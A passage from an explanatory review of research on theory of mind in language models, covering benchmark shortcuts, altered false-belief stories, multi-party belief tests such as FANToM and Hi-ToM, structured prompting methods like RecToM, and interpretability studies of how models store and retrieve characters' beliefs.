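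Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for such shortcuts in eight sets of theory-of-mind questions. They had a language model suggest simple rules, then tried each rule on questions that it hadn't seen. A rule h counted as a plausible shortcut if

A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2

where A(h) is the rule's accuracy and A₀ is the accuracy of guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. They also measured whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, predicted the right answer. Four of the eight sets had serious shortcuts, including ExploreToM. The worst was Hi-ToM, which asks about chains of beliefs such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks the beans are. One rule got 95% of its questions right: name the place where the object was when the first person in the chain left.

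Models don't necessarily use the shortcuts in a test. On the sets with shortcuts, the rules scored more than ten percentage points higher than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o can't have been following them consistently. The risk that a model uses shortcuts is greater when developers train it on such questions. Zhong and colleagues trained each of two small Qwen 2.5 models on ExploreToM in three ways. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 49.5% to at least 93% on ExploreToM but fell from 38.5% to between 31% and 33% on Hi-ToM. The larger model's accuracy also rose on ExploreToM and fell on Hi-ToM.

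Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned shortcuts instead of reasoning about beliefs. I think the drop on Hi-ToM is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hi-ToM has its own shortcut, and a model could score lower by relying on that shortcut less. But the models' written reasoning also got worse after training on ExploreToM, which supports Zhong and colleagues' interpretation.

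### Reasoning models and the flower on the suitcase

De Haan and his co-authors tested whether reasoning models still fail Ullman's alterations. They used GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with reasoning on and off. On three first-order Sally-Anne stories, every model answered every question correctly. On three second-order stories, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake.

Because newer models may have been trained on Ullman's paper, the researchers wrote new stories on the same principles. In one, Jake finds a shoe box labelled "nike shoes" that contains children's toys. Depending on the version, the box is see-through, a friend has told him about the toys, or he packed and labelled it himself. In another, Jake is driving to Leiden and reaches a road sign he can't read. In the moved-object stories, Adu puts a flower somewhere and goes to school, and Lin moves it.

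An answer got full marks only if the reasoning was right too, and half marks if the model came close or corrected itself afterwards. The table combines the published scores:

| Model | Five other alterations (10 questions) | Flower in see-through containers (2) | Flower on top of things (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
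| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude without reasoning | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The models solved most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 had failed. But when the flower was in plain view, they nearly always had Adu look for it in its old place. GPT-5 got half marks for the see-through containers, and may have benefited from a follow-up question about its answer that Claude with reasoning and R1 didn't get. (The researchers also wrote a question about Lin, who moved the flower, but published no scores for it.)

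In one of the stories that every model failed, Adu puts the flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Adu then returns to the room. Claude's reasoning summary lists these events correctly and notes that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. It then calls the story "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. It doesn't mention that the flower is now on top of the suitcase, where Adu can see it.

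This looks a lot like the learned plot. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues distinguish two steps that fit the mistake well. A reader must first decide whether a situation calls for reasoning about beliefs, and how deeply, and then reason correctly. They argue that most tests of language models overlook the first step. Claude did the second step well for a scene in which Adu can't see the flower, but that wasn't the scene it was given. Its summary may not reveal what determined the answer, though, since written reasoning can leave out the real cause.

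Results from another test suggest that more reasoning can make a model too ready to attribute false beliefs. ParaphrasedToMi rewords an older set of moved-object stories to remove some of its shortcuts. In the figures that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's o3-mini got 62.5% of false-belief questions and 65.5% of true-belief questions right when set to reason briefly. When set to reason at length, it got 99.5% and 28.5%, which gives the same average of 64%. If all its mistakes were swaps of the old and new locations, it named the old location 28 percentage points more often in false-belief stories than in true-belief ones at either setting, so the extra reasoning made it no better at distinguishing the two. By contrast, OpenAI's o1 improved from 37% to 49% on true beliefs with more reasoning and stayed near 97% or above on false ones at most settings.

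Reasoning clearly helped Claude with the other alterations. Without it, Claude answered that Jake would expect Nike shoes in the box he had just filled with toys, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer and said that Jake had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues infer that Claude could already solve the problem, and that reasoning mainly makes a model more likely to find the solution. That is plausible for this example, but the question "why?" may also have hinted that the first answer was wrong. There was also only one story for each alteration.

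They suggest that the models failed the flower stories because finding the answer requires picturing the room. This doesn't easily explain why Claude with reasoning, GPT-5 and R1 all got full marks on both questions about Jake's see-through shoe box, which also involve seeing through something. The shoe-box story may be easier because it includes the words "so you can see what is inside", whereas the aquarium story leaves the reader to work this out. It may also be easier because nobody leaves the room and comes back, which makes it less like Sally-Anne. Testing a version of the flower story that includes a statement of what Adu could see would help to separate these explanations.

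The flower stories are also ambiguous. In Ullman's version of the cat on the basket, John looks around the room, but in the flower stories Adu only enters. When he opens the door, he presumably still thinks the flower is on the chest. If he sees it straight away, he doesn't need to "look for" it, so the question suggests that he hasn't seen it. Someone could answer "chest" for either reason. The researchers didn't give these stories to people, and stronger models, which may do better, have since replaced the ones they tested.

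### What a failure shows

Ullman interprets such failures as evidence that the model never tracked beliefs and had only learned what usually happens in these stories. But the model may have tracked beliefs and missed something else about the scene. For example, a model that fails to infer that glass is see-through would reasonably conclude that John still thinks the cat is in the chest. Pi and colleagues tested whether missed inferences like this explain the failures.

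They took 14 stories in which a character reads the misleading label on a transparent container, and added the missing inferences one at a time. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with the label "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to complete "She loves eating". Each model answered every version of every story 20 times. The table shows how often it gave the real contents:

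| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is a transparent container "that anyone can see inside of" | 19% | 20% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
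| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what it says | – | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks, and visualizes what is inside | – | 56% |

Explaining that people can see into the container made no difference. Mentioning that Anna looked at it helped somewhat, and adding that she recognised the contents raised GPT-4's accuracy to 90%. The last two rows are controls, which show that the improvement didn't come just from lengthening the story or mentioning something mental.

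Pi and colleagues conclude that these models do more than match patterns. The version GPT-4 passed is no closer to a standard false-belief story than the ones it failed, so resemblance to the training data doesn't easily explain why it did better. But they say GPT-4's theory of mind is not robust, because someone who understands other people should realise without being told that Anna recognises the ice cream she is looking at.

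Keller and Eisenmann say these results show a gap in the models' knowledge of the world, which might exist because a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. This explanation doesn't fit the table very well, because the second or third version should have helped if GPT-4 had simply not known that transparent things are see-through. It seems to have missed the step from reading a label to looking at the container, and from looking to knowing what is inside. Working out what people know from what they see is a large part of theory of mind, so the failure is hard to dismiss as a mistake about physics.

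The 90% isn't very strong evidence of belief tracking either. Once the story includes Anna recognising what is inside, the model hardly has to infer anything about her. A rule such as "name what the character recognised" would also produce "ice cream" in that version and "jam" when she recognises what the label says, which is roughly what GPT-4 did. To rule this out, the researchers could have Anna recognise the contents and then leave while someone replaces the ice cream with soup. A model that follows her belief should still answer "ice cream".

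In a control experiment for *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, 757 people read altered stories of this kind, and they also failed half of the alterations. A model's failure on one of those stories can't show that it lacks theory of mind unless the same is true of the people who failed. People passed the other half, so this argument doesn't cover every mistake a model makes. Later studies such as Nickel's and de Haan's would be much easier to interpret if they had included human participants.

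*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, which Ullman co-wrote, attributes much of the disagreement to an unclear standard. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it reaches them through the same kind of computation. By the first standard, a model does well if it fails the same altered stories as people, and getting them all right makes it less like a person. To apply the second, we would need to know why the model and the people failed. People may have followed the familiar plot without noticing the change, or they may have noticed the glass but not thought about what it let the character see. The control experiment couldn't distinguish these explanations for either people or models.

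## Several people, conversations and beliefs about beliefs

Most of the stories so far have one mistaken character. When several people talk, a model has to track what each person has heard and what each thinks the others know.

### Who knows what after someone leaves

Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena agree to meet at the library at six. While Tom is out getting coffee, Priya mentions that the library closes at five, and she and Lena move the meeting to a café. Nobody tells Tom when he comes back.

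Priya and Lena both know about the café. Each also knows that the other knows and that Tom doesn't, because they saw him leave. Tom still expects to meet at the library and thinks the other two do too, so he is wrong about both the place and what his friends believe.

A reader who merged these records into one would mistakenly think Tom knows about the café. Even with a separate record for each person, the reader can make a subtler mistake, which is to answer a question about what Tom thinks Lena thinks with what Lena really thinks.

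| Question | Right answer | One record for everyone | One record per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Tom think the meeting is? | library | café | library |
| Where does Lena think Tom thinks it is? | library | café | library |
| Where does Tom think Lena thinks it is? | library | café | café |
| Where does Lena think Priya thinks it is? | café | café | café |

Only the third question exposes the subtler mistake, because only there is the first person wrong about the second.

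Now suppose Lena secretly texts Tom the new place. All three then have the same true belief about the meeting, but Priya still thinks Tom will go to the library. A list of what each person believes about the meeting would not include Priya's false belief about Tom.

The number of possible records grows quickly. With n people, there are n × (n − 1)^(k − 1) chains of k people in which nobody comes directly after themselves. For five people, there are 5 first-order records, 20 second-order, 80 third-order and 320 fourth-order. Working out only the record needed to answer a question is more practical.

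### Conversations with an absence

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, built a test from 256 conversations of this kind. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee while Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever. The test has three groups of questions:

- Belief: what breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is?
- Answerability: who could correctly say what breed Linda's dog is?
- Access: given that Linda has a golden retriever, who knows this?

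The model has to answer the last two questions as a list of names and again as a yes or no for each person. It gets credit for a set of questions only if every answer is right, since all the answers depend on who heard Linda. A model that says Kailey doesn't know the breed and then lists her among those who do has not kept a consistent record of what she knows, and Kim and colleagues call its success on the first question illusory. They also made the wrong answers to the belief questions share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so that a model can't succeed just by repeating what it has read.

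In 2023, computer science students got every question right in 87.5% of 32 sets. The June version of GPT-4 managed 12.3%, or 26.6% when it wrote out its steps. It did much better when asked whether each person knew a fact, scoring 90.3 (weighted F1, which is usually close to accuracy). But when asked to list everyone who knew the fact, it gave exactly the right people only 36.4% of the time. With about 3.8 people per fact, independent judgements that were each 90% accurate would have produced a correct list about 68% of the time. GPT-4's answers therefore depended on the form of the question as well as on who had heard what.

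When models wrote out their steps, they mistakenly counted fewer people as knowing the fact, but most models also left out more people who did know it. Later reasoning models had a similar problem with true beliefs in moved-object stories.

Surprisingly, the models did slightly better on second-order questions than on first-order ones. This is probably weak evidence that they represent nested beliefs. In the published example, the question is what Linda thinks Kailey believes. Linda saw Kailey leave and is right about Kailey's belief, so a model can answer correctly by reporting what Kailey believes, as in the second row of the table above.

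Two years later, many of the same researchers tested newer models on 64 of the conversations. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o got 11.1% of sets right when it answered directly and 40.7% when it wrote out steps. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, got 37.9%, and o3-mini got at most 1.9% at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI's o1 also did worse than GPT-4o with steps, so training a model to reason did not help more than asking an ordinary model to write out its steps. Some of the failures may be due to formatting, though, because the reasoning models scored significantly lower without extra instructions on how to present their answers.

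Newer models answer most individual questions correctly. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 got 88% of 324 FANToM belief questions right with written steps. This figure isn't comparable with the all-correct score, which requires every answer in a set to be right. A set contains about a dozen answers, so a model with an independent 88% chance of getting each one right would get only about 22% of sets entirely right.

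### What someone perceived and what they believe

To work out what Tom believes, a model has to detect that he missed the conversation about the café and then infer that he still expects to meet at the library, and it could fail at either step.

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) tried to find which step models handle poorly by having them write down the beliefs in a story instead of only answering a question about it. Their test has 895 short stories and 22,343 labelled statements, each either a fact of the story or someone's belief. In the first stage, the model reads a story and lists the facts and each character's beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In the second, it receives the reference statements and labels each in seven ways, such as whether it is true and whether the information is private, shared or public.

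Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at the first stage, scoring 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and unwarranted statements. It scored 78.5 on the plain facts but only 52.9 on first-order beliefs. At the second stage, the ten models correctly identified who had access to the information 56% to 75% of the time, while most of them identified the order of a belief more than 90% of the time. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is tracking which information each character has. GPT-5 labelled access correctly for 86% of statements in stories about persuasion but only 58% in false-belief stories, where the plot depends on somebody missing an event.

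The scores depend partly on which models wrote the reference statements and compared the answers with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference statements because it came closest to human annotators on a separate set of 21 stories. But it scored only 72.9 against the humans at the first stage, so a score of 61.6 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. When Mistral Large wrote the reference statements instead, the models' scores rose by 2 to 7 points. Using Llama 3.3 70B instead of GPT-5 to judge whether two statements meant the same thing raised the scores by 14 to 19 points. Neither change affected the ranking of the models much.

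The labels for access may also be hard to apply. Qwen3 32B correctly labelled 89% of the private statements but only 8% of the shared ones, perhaps because it used a different boundary between "shared" and "public". But this can't explain most of the errors, since only about 6% of the statements are labelled "shared".

It is also unclear how much models use such lists. Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models at writing down beliefs but last at answering ordinary questions about the same stories. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still wrote that an absent character knew what had happened.

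Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, locate the problem in the step from perception to belief. They annotated stories from FANToM and an older test, ToMi, with what each character perceives, then tested perception and belief separately. Models could identify what a character had perceived and still get the resulting belief wrong. In the library example, a model might correctly say that Tom didn't hear about the café and then answer that he will go there.

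The two findings may be compatible, because a model might be able to work out what someone perceived but not do so when asked only about belief. The thought-tracing method described below makes the model state what a character perceived before it guesses what the character thinks. When Kim and colleagues removed that step, GPT-4o's score on FANToM fell from 41.5% to 24.5%.

Models do poorly on some questions about perception even when the questions test nothing else. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 types of task taken from or inspired by psychology. Most scores for emotions and desires were between 80% and 95%, but the median for perception was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that models kept choosing the same wrong answer, such as how the scene looks from the narrator's position, or that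 some questions were faulty. The perception tasks include imagining a scene from another person's position, which is harder than noticing that someone was out of the room. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

### Chains of beliefs

Hi-ToM, a test from 2023, goes up to fourth-order beliefs. Several people enter a room, move an object between containers and leave at different times. Some of them also tell others where it is, publicly or in private, and they may lie. The model chooses from 15 containers. Lei and colleagues used 80 questions of each order, and had the models write out their steps:

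| Order of belief | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (where the object is) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | 60% | 93% | 89% |
| 3 | 69% | 85% | 84% |
| 4 | 71% | 84% | 85% |

All three models were less accurate on nested beliefs, but accuracy didn't fall steadily with each level. GPT-5.4 did worst at second order, although with 80 questions the difference between 60% and 71% could be chance. Tong and colleagues also found accuracy about 15% lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones. Lei and colleagues didn't test people, who would probably struggle with the longest chains too.

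The perfect scores in the first row show that the models remembered where the object ended up. But that question depends only on the last move, while a question about nested beliefs may depend on an earlier location and the order in which people left, so memory could still be a problem. A better control would be "Where was the object when Emma left?", which requires the same kind of recall but no reasoning about beliefs. Zhong and colleagues' shortcut for Hi-ToM also requires only that recall. If GPT-5.4 could answer the control question reliably but still got nested questions wrong, memory would not be the main problem.

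FANToM provides some indirect evidence. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 the whole conversation instead of only the relevant part, the share of question sets it got completely right fell from 12.3% to 4.5%. Its score on plain factual questions fell only from 62.9 to 61.0. The longer text therefore made it harder for GPT-4 to keep track of who knew what, though it could still find the facts about as well.

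Another way to separate the two is to mix questions about nested mental states with questions that need only memory of the same story. The Imposing Memory test, which de Haan and colleagues used alongside their altered stories, does this with true-or-false questions.

Models can sometimes handle longer chains of beliefs about beliefs. Street and colleagues (2024) tested beliefs and other mental states up to sixth order, and de Haan and colleagues summarise the results for GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM, a Google model, as adult or near-adult. The length of the chain alone is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's trouble with second-order questions in Hi-ToM, which also requires keeping track of entrances, exits and lies.

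### Does longer reasoning make it worse?

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. On Hi-ToM, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 54.9%, while DeepSeek V3 scored 69.4%. Turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 55.8% to 48.1% but raised Qwen3 32B's from 58.6% to 68.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning harms performance on complex theory-of-mind tasks.

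But they limited the models' output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. R1's wrong answers were mostly between 8,000 and 10,000 characters long, which is about how much English text fits in 2,048 tokens, so the limit may have cut off many of them before R1 reached an answer. In another experiment, the researchers stopped Qwen3 8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, and its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. That fits their explanation, but we would also expect it if the model had often run out of tokens.

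They also found that R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1% when they removed the 15 options, and Qwen3 8B with reasoning improved by a similar amount. In their example, the model tries to justify one container after another when it has the options, but follows the story in order without them. This effect seems more convincing than the one for length, although removing the options may also have shortened the reasoning.

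### Keeping the records separate

Several methods make a model explicitly separate what each character knows. The simplest, SimToM, has the model first cut the story down to what the character in question perceived and then answer from the shortened version. For Tom, this removes the conversation about the café, so the library is the only meeting place left in the text.

SymbolicToM builds graphs of what each character believes and what they think others believe, and updates them after each sentence of the story. TimeToM gives each character a timeline of beliefs. It answers nested questions, such as what one character thinks another believes, by finding the periods when those characters could share information.

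Lei and colleagues developed a method, RecToM, which builds each person's view inside the previous person's. Let P be a record of the state of the scene after each event, and F_a(P) the same record as person a would have it. At each step t, the state in a's record is:

- the state in P, if a can observe it
- otherwise, the previous state in a's own record, updated with anything a has learned since

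The statement "a believes X" is true in P exactly when X is true at the end of F_a(P). To find out where Tom thinks Lena thinks the meeting is, the method first builds F_Tom(P), in which the plan never changed, and then builds Lena's record from that one:

F_Lena(F_Tom(P)) → library

Building Lena's record directly from P would give "café", which is the subtler mistake in the first table. The method also handles the secret text, which Priya's record doesn't contain, so F_Tom(F_Priya(P)) still gives "library" even though Tom now knows about the café.

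The next table compares the methods on the same 400 Hi-ToM questions. SymbolicToM was run only on two of the models.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps only | 77.8% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| SimToM (filtered story) | 89.8% | 91.3% | 90.8% | 83.8% |
| TimeToM (timelines) | 90.3% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 70.3% |
| SymbolicToM (belief graphs) | 69.8% | – | 78.0% | – |
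| RecToM (nested views) | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 99.5% |

Filtering helped GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 considerably but made almost no difference to the other two models. Belief graphs did worse than written steps alone. Lei and colleagues attribute this mainly to wrong graph updates in the parts of Hi-ToM where people tell each other things.

RecToM's near-perfect scores show that these models can answer the questions when a procedure keeps the views separate. But the procedure also gives the models rules about who can observe what, such as that everyone notices when someone enters or leaves the room, so they don't have to work these out themselves. Everyday conversations don't come with such rules, and the researchers acknowledge that open-ended settings may need more. RecToM also treats beliefs as certain. Tom might wonder whether his friends changed the plan while he was out, but his record would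 list only the library.

To find out which part of the method mattered, they had the models update the records themselves instead of using fixed code. GPT-5.4 still scored 100%. When they kept the nesting but replaced the states with a list of the events each person had observed, GPT-5.4 scored 93%. So it could update the records itself, but it did better when it wrote down the state of the scene after each event.

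### Weighing guesses about a belief

Thought tracing, the method in the 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, follows one character through a text and allows for uncertainty about what that character is thinking. At each step, the model describes what the character perceived and extends four guesses about the character's thoughts. When the character acts or speaks, the model rates how likely this would be under each guess, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", and the ratings become the guesses' weights.

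Suppose Tom comes back and says, "I'll walk over to the library later," and the three guesses are that he expects to meet at the library, that he expects to meet at the café, and that he isn't sure. If the model gives his remark probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 under these guesses, dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives weights of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33. When a few guesses have nearly all the weight, the method draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which drops most of the unlikely ones. Finally, the model summarises the weighted guesses for each step and adds the summaries to the text before it answers questions.

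On FANToM, thought tracing raised GPT-4o's all-correct score from 11.1% to 41.5%, about the same as ordinary written steps did. Combining the two raised it to 54.7%. On reworded moved-object stories, thought tracing raised accuracy from 59.5% to 76.0%, compared with 67.0% for written steps alone.

Weighing the guesses contributed less than the method's name suggests. Giving every guess the same weight didn't change GPT-4o's FANToM score and lowered its score on the moved-object stories by only 4.2 points. Removing the statements about perception lowered those scores by 17.0 and 16.2 points, respectively. It makes sense that weighing didn't help on FANToM, because what people say after they return often reveals little about what they think they missed. It should matter more when a character's actions are the main evidence, as when someone searches a house for an unnamed object.

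### Do reasoning models still need this help?

On BigToM's simple stories, GPT-5.4 gets 99% of belief questions right when it writes out its steps, and RecToM adds only half a percentage point. On FANToM's belief questions, however, filtering the conversation helped all four models in the 2026 comparison by between 2 and 6 points, and RecToM raised GPT-5.4's score from 88.0% to 97.5%. On Hi-ToM, all four models needed the nested views to get close to 100%.

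The comparison may exaggerate how much GPT-5.4 needs RecToM's structure. GPT-5.4 used about 600 tokens per Hi-ToM question with written steps and 6,600 with RecToM. Gemini 3 Flash used about 1,100 tokens for its written steps and scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.4. Lei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort only for RecToM, which scored 100% with GPT-5.4 even at the lowest setting. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer without RecToM would show whether it needs the structure or just more tokens. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.4, and they may need less help with both tests.

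### One writer or several

Another way to separate what the characters know is to give each one its own model, which receives only what that character could know. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that this did worse than having a single model write every part with access to everyone's private information.

Writing a conversation between two people is easier for one model than for two. If the same model writes both Tom's and Lena's parts, Lena never has to find out what Tom knows, and the model can steer the conversation towards something they both want. When a separate model writes each part, Tom and Lena have to ask questions, notice misunderstandings and decide what to reveal.

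A convincing dialogue written by one model is therefore weak evidence that the model could do well as just one of the participants. The dialogue may also contain leaks, where a character acts on information that only the writer has. A single model wrote FANToM's conversations, and Kim and colleagues instructed it that when a character returned, it should not mention details of what the others had discussed. A reader can check for leaks by asking, for each line, how the character could have known what they say. But even a dialogue without leaks wouldn't show that the model could do without the writer's view, because it might have used that view to decide what to leave out.

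## How a belief is stored and selected inside the model

A model that writes both Tom's and Lena's lines has to keep track of what each of them knows separately somewhere in its computation. In models with public weights, researchers can look for the difference between the two characters' knowledge in the activations, then change it to see whether the model's answers change. Such experiments can test Andreas's claims that models represent the beliefs of people in a text (C1) and that these representations affect what the models write (C2).

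### Reading, pushing and copying activations

A transformer passes each token through a series of layers (80 in Llama 3 70B). Each token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The model predicts the next word from the last token, so the relevant information has to reach that token before the model can answer a question about Anna.

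Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give the example of a model that reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. Researchers can find where the model stores the colour by pairing this story with one that is identical except that the colour is red.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations a by a weight and adds up the results:

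score = w · a + b

Researchers choose w and b so that the score is positive for red stories and negative for blue ones. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain information about the colour.

Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction. For example, researchers can subtract the average activations in blue stories from the average in red ones to get a vector v, and add a multiple of it while the model reads a blue story:

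a_new = a + αv

If the answer turns red, this direction can affect the answer. But a strong push may produce activations that never occur in normal use.

An interchange intervention instead copies activations that the model itself produced. Researchers can copy all of a token's numbers or only the part in a subspace, a small set of directions among the thousands available. If P picks out that part and I leaves the activations as they are, then:

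a_new = P a_red + (I − P) a_blue

Suppose the activations were just two numbers, (3, 5) in the blue story and (−3, 1) in the red one, and the first number held the colour. Copying only that number from the red story into the blue one gives (−3, 5). If the model now answers "red", the copied part controls the colour. The test is quite specific because the answer should change to red, not to another colour.

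### Noor and the oat milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for two points of view at once in Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. In one of their stories, from BigToM, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a sentence about what the pitcher contains, then trained probes to tell whether the sentence was true according to Noor and according to a reader who knows everything.

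| Added sentence | Noor saw the swap | Noor didn't see the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | true for both | true for the reader only |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | false for both | true for Noor only |

A probe that could read only what is really in the pitcher, or only whether Noor saw the swap, would be right about what Noor believes half the time. Even if the activations contained both facts separately, a linear probe could get only three of the four cases right, or 75%. It could do better only if the model had already combined the two facts in its activations.

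Many attention heads encoded the reader's point of view, but most did no better than chance on Noor's. A group in the middle layers scored above 80%. This suggests that the model works out what Noor thinks, though the margin over 75% may be small, and the best of about a thousand heads will score a little too high by luck. A probe also can't distinguish a representation of Noor's belief from the result of a rule such as "if she didn't see it, name the first kind of milk".

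Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads in the direction for "true for Noor but false for the reader". The table shows the percentage of belief questions that each model answered correctly, and the percentage of stories for which it got both versions right:

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
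| DeepSeek 7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek 7B, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering Mistral in random directions had almost no effect, so the effect depended on the direction used. However, both models got worse at true beliefs, partly because they gave more invalid answers. This direction represents disagreement between Noor and the reader, so steering along it may make the model treat characters as mistaken whether they are or not, much as the "think" vector did in OLMo 2. Mistral gained much more than it lost, but DeepSeek got hardly any more stories fully right.

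Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on 12 Llama 2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes read the facts almost perfectly, with 95% accuracy even in the smallest model. Their accuracy on the character's belief was about 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 60% in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Instruction tuning raised accuracy on the character's belief by up to 29 percentage points in smaller models.

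A large probe can fit meaningless patterns, so Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels. These probes did no better than chance. Probes that received only a small part of the activations kept most of their accuracy, which suggests that the information is fairly compact.

They then changed the prompts in four ways. The character's belief generally became harder to read when they added ten random tokens before the added sentence, an unrelated sentence from another story, or a note that the sentence referred to the end of the story. The researchers had expected the note to help. Accuracy rose only when the prompt stated the character's initial belief. Accuracy for the facts stayed at about 95% or better under all four changes. The character's belief therefore seems more fragile inside these models than the facts, which fits the models' behavioural failures on altered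 stories. But the probes read only the last token, so some of the information might have moved elsewhere instead of disappearing.

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models, this time with a vector computed from the difference between positive and negative answers. This raised the share of stories in which Llama 2 13B Chat got both versions right from 47% to 91%, with gains on both true and false beliefs. They describe the vector as one for taking another agent's perspective. But it also improved results on control stories in which the event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee, so it may simply make correct answers more probable.

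### Looking back through the story

Probes and steering show that a model contains information about a belief and that this information can affect its answer, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash and colleagues tried to trace the whole process, mainly in Llama 3 70B Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model got 95% of such questions right.

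According to their account, the model first notes the order in which things appear. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second. Prakash and colleagues call these notes ordering IDs. The model then links each character and object to the drink by placing copies of their IDs at the word for the drink. When the question arrives, it works in two steps:

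1. It uses the IDs of Carla and the cup to find the matching drink, and retrieves that drink's ID ("second").
2. It uses this ID to find the word itself ("coffee").

Each step is a "lookback". The later token holds a pointer, the earlier token holds a matching address, and next to the address is the information to retrieve. An attention head compares them. It computes a vector q from the later token and a vector k from each earlier token, and gives the earlier token s this share of its attention:

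share(s) = exp(q · k_s / √d) / Σ exp(q · k_t / √d)

The sum is over all the tokens t that the head can attend to, and d is the number of dimensions in each vector. If the scaled products are 5 for "coffee" and 0 for "beer", and we ignore every other token, "coffee" gets 99.3% of the attention. Most of the information the head brings forward therefore comes from the "coffee" token.

The experiments place the steps at different depths:

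| Layers | What the model holds |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | The IDs of characters and objects, at their own words |
| 33–38 | The IDs of the character, object and drink together, at the word for the drink |
| 34–52 | The ID of the right drink, at the end of the question |
| After 56 | The drink itself, at the end of the question |

The best evidence comes from copying an ID into a story where it points to something else. The researchers' slides, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, give a second story in which Carla first fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. The answer about Carla's cup is "tea", the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the end of this question into the original story. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", while copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer".

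"Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories, but we would expect it if the copied activations meant "the first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer. If the model had already retrieved the word "tea", we would not expect this answer.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the IDs of the characters and objects. This had little effect when the model could also update the copies of those IDs at the drinks, because the pointer and the address changed together. When the researchers held those copies fixed, the model answered with the other drink.

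A further lookback handles what characters can see. If the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model should say that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Without that sentence, it should answer "unknown". The model creates an ID for the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of this ID to retrieve information from that sentence. Between layers 24 and 31, changing the activations of both the sentence and the later tokens makes the model treat Bob as having seen Carla, but changing only one set doesn't. This is the expected result if a pointer and an address have to match. Prakash and colleagues think that the model retrieves the ordering ID of the person Bob can see, but they can't confirm this because their stories have only two characters.

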